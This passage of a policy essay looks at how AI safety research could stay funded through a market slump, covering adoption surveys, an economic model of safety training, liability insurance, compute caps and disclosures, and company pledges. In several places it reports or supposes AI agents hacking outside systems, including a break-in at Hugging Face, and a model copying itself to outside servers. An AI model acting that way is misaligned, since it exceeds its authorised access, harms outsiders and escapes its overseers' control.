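| Lack of skills | 70% | 60% | 28–36% |
| Legal or regulatory worries | 54% | 28% | 24–31%, including security |
| Privacy | 53% | not listed | not listed separately |
| Cost | 38% | 23% | 34–41% |
| Poor output | not listed | not listed | 10–15% |
| No use or unclear benefit | 18% | 71% | 22–34% |

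Other surveys seem to contradict this. Gallagher, an insurance broker, found that errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) topped the list of perceived risks, at 57%. In AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026), accuracy was the feature buyers most wanted. Both companies have a commercial interest in these worries, but the results differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. A manager can rank errors as the biggest risk and use AI anyway. DSIT found that accuracy and data security were firms' main worries about using AI safely, but that for most of them these worries neither prevented nor delayed its use.

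Poor output is therefore a main obstacle for perhaps one firm in eight. Including security, privacy and legal worries raises the share to somewhere between a quarter and a half, but better models can remove only part of those worries. For example, a firm that doesn't know whether the law allows it to use AI on patient records would still not know if the model made fewer errors.

Unreliable AI also takes up workers' time at firms that have already adopted it. Two-thirds of the British firms using AI told DSIT that people put significant effort into working on or checking its output. Suppose a letter takes 20 minutes to write by hand. If AI drafts it in 2 minutes and the writer spends 10 minutes checking it, the saving is 8 minutes. If the writer trusted the draft enough to check it in 4 minutes, the saving would be 14 minutes, even though the AI writes no faster.

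Reliability probably matters more for agents, which act as well as write. In the DSIT survey, 32% of firms expected significant barriers to using agents, compared with 18% for text generation. Peck reports that banks are holding back because they might have to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want. Rob Hornby of the consultancy AlixPartners told her that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity".

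Unreliability explains a minority of the delay in 2025 and 2026, while a lack of skills and the lack of an obvious use explain more. A developer that can make AI more reliable still has a large market.

### How a provider earns money from safety

Tsoy's model shows why a developer might pay for safety even if it is never liable for its model's mistakes. Suppose 20 travel agencies compete with one another and rent a chatbot from the same provider. When the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency adds as much training on its own data as it likes, and finally decides how much to sell. Its cost for each sale is

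$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, $b$ is how expensive errors are, $k$ is the agency's own training and $n$ the provider's. The exponent $\beta$ is how quickly training removes errors. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because the provider's general data fit an agency's customers less well than its own data do.

In an illustration with $\beta=1$ and $\rho=\tfrac12$, errors cost each agency $400,000 a year divided by its total units of training, and each unit costs $1,000. The twentieth unit saves the agency $1,053 and the twenty-first only $952, so it wants 20 units in all. If the provider does 25 units of general training, these are worth 5 of the agency's own, and the agency buys the other 15. If the provider does 100, they are worth 10, and the agency buys 10. The chatbot is equally safe either way, but the agency spends $5,000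 less in the second case.

The provider invests because of that saving. An agency that spends less on training can afford a higher fee, and a provider with equal bargaining power gets half of the saving. In this example, the provider's most profitable choice is 25 units. Going on to 100 would cost it $75,000 and save the agencies $100,000 in total, but it would collect only $50,000 of that. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the extra training, but each negotiates its fee separately.

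Competition between the agencies pushes their spending up. An agency with fewer costly mistakes can undercut its rivals and take their customers, a gain to the agency that is mostly a loss to the others. If their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, each agency ends up with 20 units of training, when about 8 would maximise the combined profits of the agencies and the provider. (Those profits leave out any harm to travellers that the agencies don't pay for.)

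Adding more agencies lowers safety at first. Each agency sells less, so it has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training. In the same example, total training per agency falls from 39 units with two agencies to 20 with twenty and about 13 with fifty. Beyond that, the agencies stop buying their own training and the provider supplies it instead, because one round of the provider's training serves every customer. The total then rises with the number of agencies, though only slightly in this example.

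The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. Halving the provider's training costs makes it do 100 units instead of 25, but the agencies cut their own training enough that the total stays at 20. Halving the agencies' costs raises the total to 28, even though the provider cuts back to about 6 units. A subsidy to the provider makes the chatbot safer only when the agencies buy no training themselves. Fines for accidents also raise the total but reduce profits, and a minimum standard that is too strict could make the agencies give up the chatbot.

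### Which weak returns raise safety spending

In the model, the effect on safety spending also depends on why AI disappoints its users. If errors turn out to be twice as expensive, each agency's total training rises from 20 units to 28. If customers buy half as much, it falls to 14. If AI saves less than the agencies hoped only because their old way of working was cheaper than they had thought, training stays at 20, provided the chatbot is still worth using. Weak returns therefore raise safety spending only when mistakes cause them. A firm that is waiting to adopt AI because its staff lack skills gives its provider no reason to spend more on safety.

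Some of the model's assumptions weaken the case for safety spending and others strengthen it. Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical, so they all adopt AI or none does. The model therefore leaves out the hesitant bank and the new customers a safer product could win. Winning those customers may be the largest commercial reward for reliability. But Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, that regulators enforce rules perfectly, and that providers can always afford a profitable investment, which may not be true of a developer short of money.

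Most of the results hold with several competing providers, as long as customers find it hard to switch. Fees fall, but the amount of training stays the same. If switching were free, providers would compete away the profit that pays for the training.

### Liability and insurance

In Tsoy's model, making developers legally responsible for accidents doesn't always strengthen the incentive to spend on safety. Moving existing liability from the travel agencies to the provider changes only the price, because the provider adds its expected bill to the fee. New liability raises safety spending if training can prevent the harm, but otherwise the extra cost gives everyone less reason to invest.

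*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* separates AI accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders. An example of the first is a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down a client's systems. An example of the second is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes. Customers punish the first kind by leaving, and according to the paper, the developer that solves hallucinations should gain a large advantage. Outsiders hurt by the second kind can't punish the developer this way because they have no contract with it to cancel.

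The reinsurer Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla already sell insurance against AI errors. An insurer that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to inspect the product first, so a nervous buyer can take its willingness to insure as some evidence that the product is reliable. Other insurers have begun excluding AI losses from their ordinary policies. Almost all policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure and cap the payment for a single claim, so the largest disasters are mostly uninsured.

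Liability also works badly when a disaster would cost more than the company can pay. Suppose an AI accident has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The paper estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If the developer had to buy that much insurance, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. An insurer that cut the premium for safer practices would triple the developer's incentive to $300 million a year, still less than a third of the expected damage.

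A shortage of money weakens the incentive further. The paper draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that fears bankruptcy from a lawsuit takes extra care, while one that fears bankruptcy from poor sales takes less. According to the paper, AI start-ups worry more about falling behind than about being sued. In a slump, liability may therefore have the least effect on the developers that most need that incentive.

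The paper's remedy is compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic harm to outsiders, ideally from an insurer that the developers own together. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer now uses the institute's findings to set premiums. A joint insurer could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone because rivals would copy it.

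The author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company. Insurers have a mixed record as regulators. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance before the accident. Studies of pollution insurance find that it sometimes makes frequent small leaks worse but tends to reduce catastrophic ones, which supports the narrow version of the proposal. AI accidents would be harder to price than leaking storage tanks, since insurers have done badly with dangers nobody had anticipated.

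### Safety work that serves both ends

Customers pay to prevent harms they expect to see. A firm that gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year will notice a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, because it will happen about ten times. The firm has only a one-in-a-thousand chance in a given year of meeting a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks. Across 10,000 such firms, the rare fault would still occur about ten times a year, but no single customer has much reason to pay for removing it. If the harm falls on outsiders, even a customer whose agent causes it may have too little reason to pay.

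Commercial spending therefore helps prevent rare catastrophes mainly through methods that also prevent everyday failures. The best example is control over agents. A bank worried about unwanted purchases needs limits on what an agent can do, a record of its actions and a second system that can stop it. The same tools could catch an agent trying to break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Security work against hijacked agents and stolen data also helps with both problems, as does training models to follow instructions, though many experts doubt that today's training methods will be enough for much more capable systems.

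Customers have little reason to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities or for research on controlling future systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers cited in the insurance paper, about 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer said it should be prioritized "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This suggests that researchers think catastrophic risks are more neglected than everyday ones.

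Improving reliability can also make AI less safe. Much of the work that makes an agent dependable makes it more capable, so a developer's spending to win over cautious banks may speed up the race. A bank that trusts the agent will probably give it access to more accounts, so a rare fault can do more damage.

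## Ways to keep safety work funded through a slump

Businesses will pay for an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes, but hardly any will pay for research on controlling future systems. For that research to survive a slump, someone has to promise money, chips or access before it starts, in a form that is hard to take back.

| Instrument | What it fixes in advance | Who pays | When revenue falls | Easiest way round it |
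|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified disclosure of computing power | A duty to report, but no amount | The developer | A cut to safety shows up within weeks | Using chips outside the audit |
| Cap on capability research | The largest share of chips for making models more capable | The developer, through slower progress | Spare chips can't go into the race | Calling capability research something else |
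| Minimum safety share | The smallest share of chips for safety | The developer | Safety shrinks along with the company | Counting product work as safety |
| Public fund with a trigger | A formula for extra money | Taxpayers | Funding rises | Developers cut their own spending |
| Endowment or reserve | A sum of money | Donors | Grants continue | Keeping the money in AI shares |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to the company | Donors and the developer | Access stays cheap, but donations may shrink | Redacting reports or ending the arrangement |

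### Protecting safety and slowing the race

A developer could obey a strict limit on the speed of AI development and still lay off its safety researchers. It could also double its safety budget along with all its other spending, and reach dangerous capabilities just as soon.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing development instead of only spending more on safety. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers would have used it to study.

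Suppose safety researchers need 24 months to learn how to control a certain kind of model, and the developer will have built it in 12. If 8 of those 24 months are experiments that must be done in sequence, doubling the staff shortens only the other 16, and the work takes 16 months. The researchers would then need a four-month delay to finish in time. If a slump halves the staff instead, the work takes 40 months, and a four-month delay would still leave them 24 months late. In Gan's model, moving customers' chips into safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while the strictest shared limit on speed cuts it to 6%.

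### Counting the chips and capping research

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, want developers to publish audited breakdowns of their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. Each developer would log every job that runs on its chips and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer had not counted as capability research. Developers would first report under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and later in their financial disclosures, where a false figure brings real liability.

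Disclosing compute allocation doesn't protect a safety budget by itself, but it makes the budget difficult to cut quietly. If OpenAI had published its compute allocation figures in 2023, outsiders would have seen within weeks that its Superalignment team was getting far less than 20% of the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule about the pace of AI development needs this kind of checking, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

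The other half of the proposal is a cap on capability research, for example 15% of a developer's computing power from January 2027. That would be a drastic change. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of it went on research and less than a third on serving customers. To estimate the effect of a cap, one can use a formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

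$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

Dean and Larsen's hypothetical developer puts 64% of its chips into capability research. Capping that share at 15% would leave capability research with 23% of its original computing power. If progress scales with computing power raised to the power 0.45, it would run at roughly half speed, since $0.23^{0.45}$ is about 0.52. If AI does most of the research labour, the cap would reduce labour as well, and progress could fall to about a quarter of its original speed. Dean and Larsen estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI building better AI, by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

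A slump would make the cap more useful, because a developer might otherwise use its spare chips for more capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a capped developer, 51% of chips serve customers and 19% go to capability research. If customers used two-fifths less, about 20% of the chips would be free, enough to double capability research. Under the cap, the developer would instead have to use them for safety research, lower its prices or leave them idle. It would not have to choose safety research, though, and a company short of cash might cancel the chips.

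Developers could evade the cap by using another company's chips or by relabelling research. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even with companies trying to cheat. If that means 6% of a developer's total computing, the error would exceed the 4% that their example gives to research that doesn't improve capabilities, so an auditor could miss a developer ending all its safety research. The audit would be better at catching a company that spent 40% of its computing on capability research under a 15% cap. Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything a company does as capability work would be the simplest rule to enforce, but it would leave developers no room to spend the remaining chips on safety.

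In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), project members elifland and romeo weigh the cap on AI R&D compute against a rule that developers may use only models some months old for their own research. Ideally they would combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the delay has longer-term benefits. A delay costs a developer no cash, so a slump wouldn't threaten it, but it doesn't fund safety work.

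### A minimum share for safety

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the US government require developers to use, for example, at least 25% of their computing for safety and at least 70% for customers, leaving 5% for everything else. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in July, so 25% of all its computing would be more than four times as much. To discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, the rule would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the chips used for safety, since a developer gains much less from a breakthrough that its rivals can read.

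The developer that cut its budget to $210 billion and protected its race spending had $10 billion left for safety. A rule reserving at least 20% of the budget for safety would have kept $42 billion for it.

The minimum share for customers could undo some of this protection. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, with 70 serving customers and 25 doing safety research, and customer demand halves to 35 chips. To keep customers at 70% of its computing, the developer would have to either cut prices until they filled 70 chips again or shrink to 50 chips, which would leave 12.5 for safety at the same 25% share. Basing the safety minimum on average computing over the past three years would soften the fall, but it would also add to the developer's costs just after its sales had collapsed.

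### Public money and endowments

Governments can usually still borrow when start-ups can't. Suppose a government promises $300 million a year for safety research, rising to $900 million when private funding dries up. If a fall in developers' own safety spending triggers the increase, developers can cut that spending and let taxpayers fill the gap, much as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model trained their chatbots less when the provider trained them more. A better trigger is one that no developer controls, such as the total that AI companies raise from investors.

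The extra money would buy more in a slump, because chips become cheaper to rent and developers may be laying off safety researchers. But developers own the strongest models, so publicly funded researchers would also need guaranteed access to them. A crash would also reduce tax receipts, and a legislature looking for savings can repeal a funding formula. A government could avoid this by collecting the money during the boom. For example, a 0.1% levy on the roughly $730 billion that the four big spenders plan to invest in 2026 would raise about $730 million.

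A private endowment can also keep safety work funded through a slump by spending only a small share of its value each year. At 4% a year, $1 billion pays out $40 million, as much as Open Philanthropy's 2025 programme for technical research. Funding 300 safety researchers and their computing at $600 million a year would take a $15 billion endowment. Endowments could therefore keep charities and university groups going but could hardly replace a large developer's safety team.

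Spreading a donor's assets gives limited protection, because other investments tend to fall in the same crash. The donor with $6 billion of a $10 billion fortune in AI shares could give $310 million a year after a crash instead of $500 million. With only $2 billion in AI shares, the donor could still give only $370 million. A reserve works better, since $2.5 billion in short-term government bonds would cover five years of grants at the full $500 million. But the donor would earn less if AI boomed, when the danger from it would be greatest.

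### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports a promise Anthropic made in September. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says six METR staff get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

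Embedded evaluators can notice when a company cuts back its safety research, though they don't fund it. Giving them access costs a developer little, so one that was short of cash would have little reason to end it, but one that was cutting corners might want to. The evaluators' own funding is less secure. METR depends on donations, which could shrink in a crash in AI shares just as developers were cutting their safety teams.

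Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay about $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply there, and those who earn the same will probably depend on people with money in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen auditing Enron. He argues that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

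### Should the companies set the pace?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't limit how fast models improve, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing models as fast as it can. It also sets no minimum for safety spending and creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

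*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the result self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can't do much if executives can ignore it, so the board committee may be the most useful of the four layers.

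Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. OpenAI's leaders said they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

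OpenAI announced its delay while it was struggling to raise money, but this is weak evidence that a developer in trouble would keep paying for safety research, because putting off a training run can also save cash. The delays may also gain less time than they appear to. Lifland warns that if companies delay training without slowing their software research, the improvements accumulate and arrive in a burst once training resumes.

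Karpf's main objection is that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. The company's record partly supports him, since it dropped its promise to pause in February. In October a draft bill leaked from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. But a month later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. Both positions matter for safety budgets, because state laws and lawsuits still constrain a company in a year when its own promises have become expensive.

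Amodei replies that he wants governments to impose the rules, and that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. He also thinks competition can raise standards. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. That pressure depends on companies competing for staff, which they would do less in a slump. Karpf's objection therefore seems right about voluntary measures but weaker against legally required audited disclosure.

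### What a crash would do to politics

A crash could also change which laws are possible. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that it would create an opportunity for restrictions, but this assumes that public anger would be broad and that groups with different complaints, from artists to environmentalists, would work together. A commenter objected that cloud companies would suffer more than developers, who could cut their research spending quickly and would benefit from cheap chips. Another expected stronger companies to buy the failed ones, and only investors to be angry. That might still be a lot of people, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned shares.

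Todd fears that a crash would discredit the people who had warned about powerful AI, which assumes that lawmakers judge the technology by share prices. Critics could also cite every forecast that had not come true as evidence of a moral panic. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* is closer to Todd's view than it looks, because it also predicts ridicule for anyone who talks about powerful AI after a crash. It proposes relying on other grievances, such as copyright and jobs, but laws about those would do little for safety research.

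In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects AI progress to survive a bust because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. AI policy would do worse, because its advocates earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others did. Leicht expects both safety policy and pro-industry policy to lose support while populist attacks on AI gain it, and advises advocates who staked their reputations on rapid progress to go quiet until the conversation picks up again. But they would then miss any window for new rules, and fewer people would be left to defend safety budgets.

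Autumn 2026 has been only a weak test of these predictions. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value, but no frontier developer failed, and Anthropic raised $81 billion during the slide. The falls don't seem to have stopped the warnings, since on 30 November, after the worst of the falls, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI progress. But the falls haven't produced a binding limit on speed either. The accord came before them, and Amodei's five elements are only an outline for a law.

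Models kept improving while share prices fell, as Leicht expected, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still a reason for concern. Lawmakers would probably find the warnings much easier to dismiss after a crash in which AI progress had stalled too.
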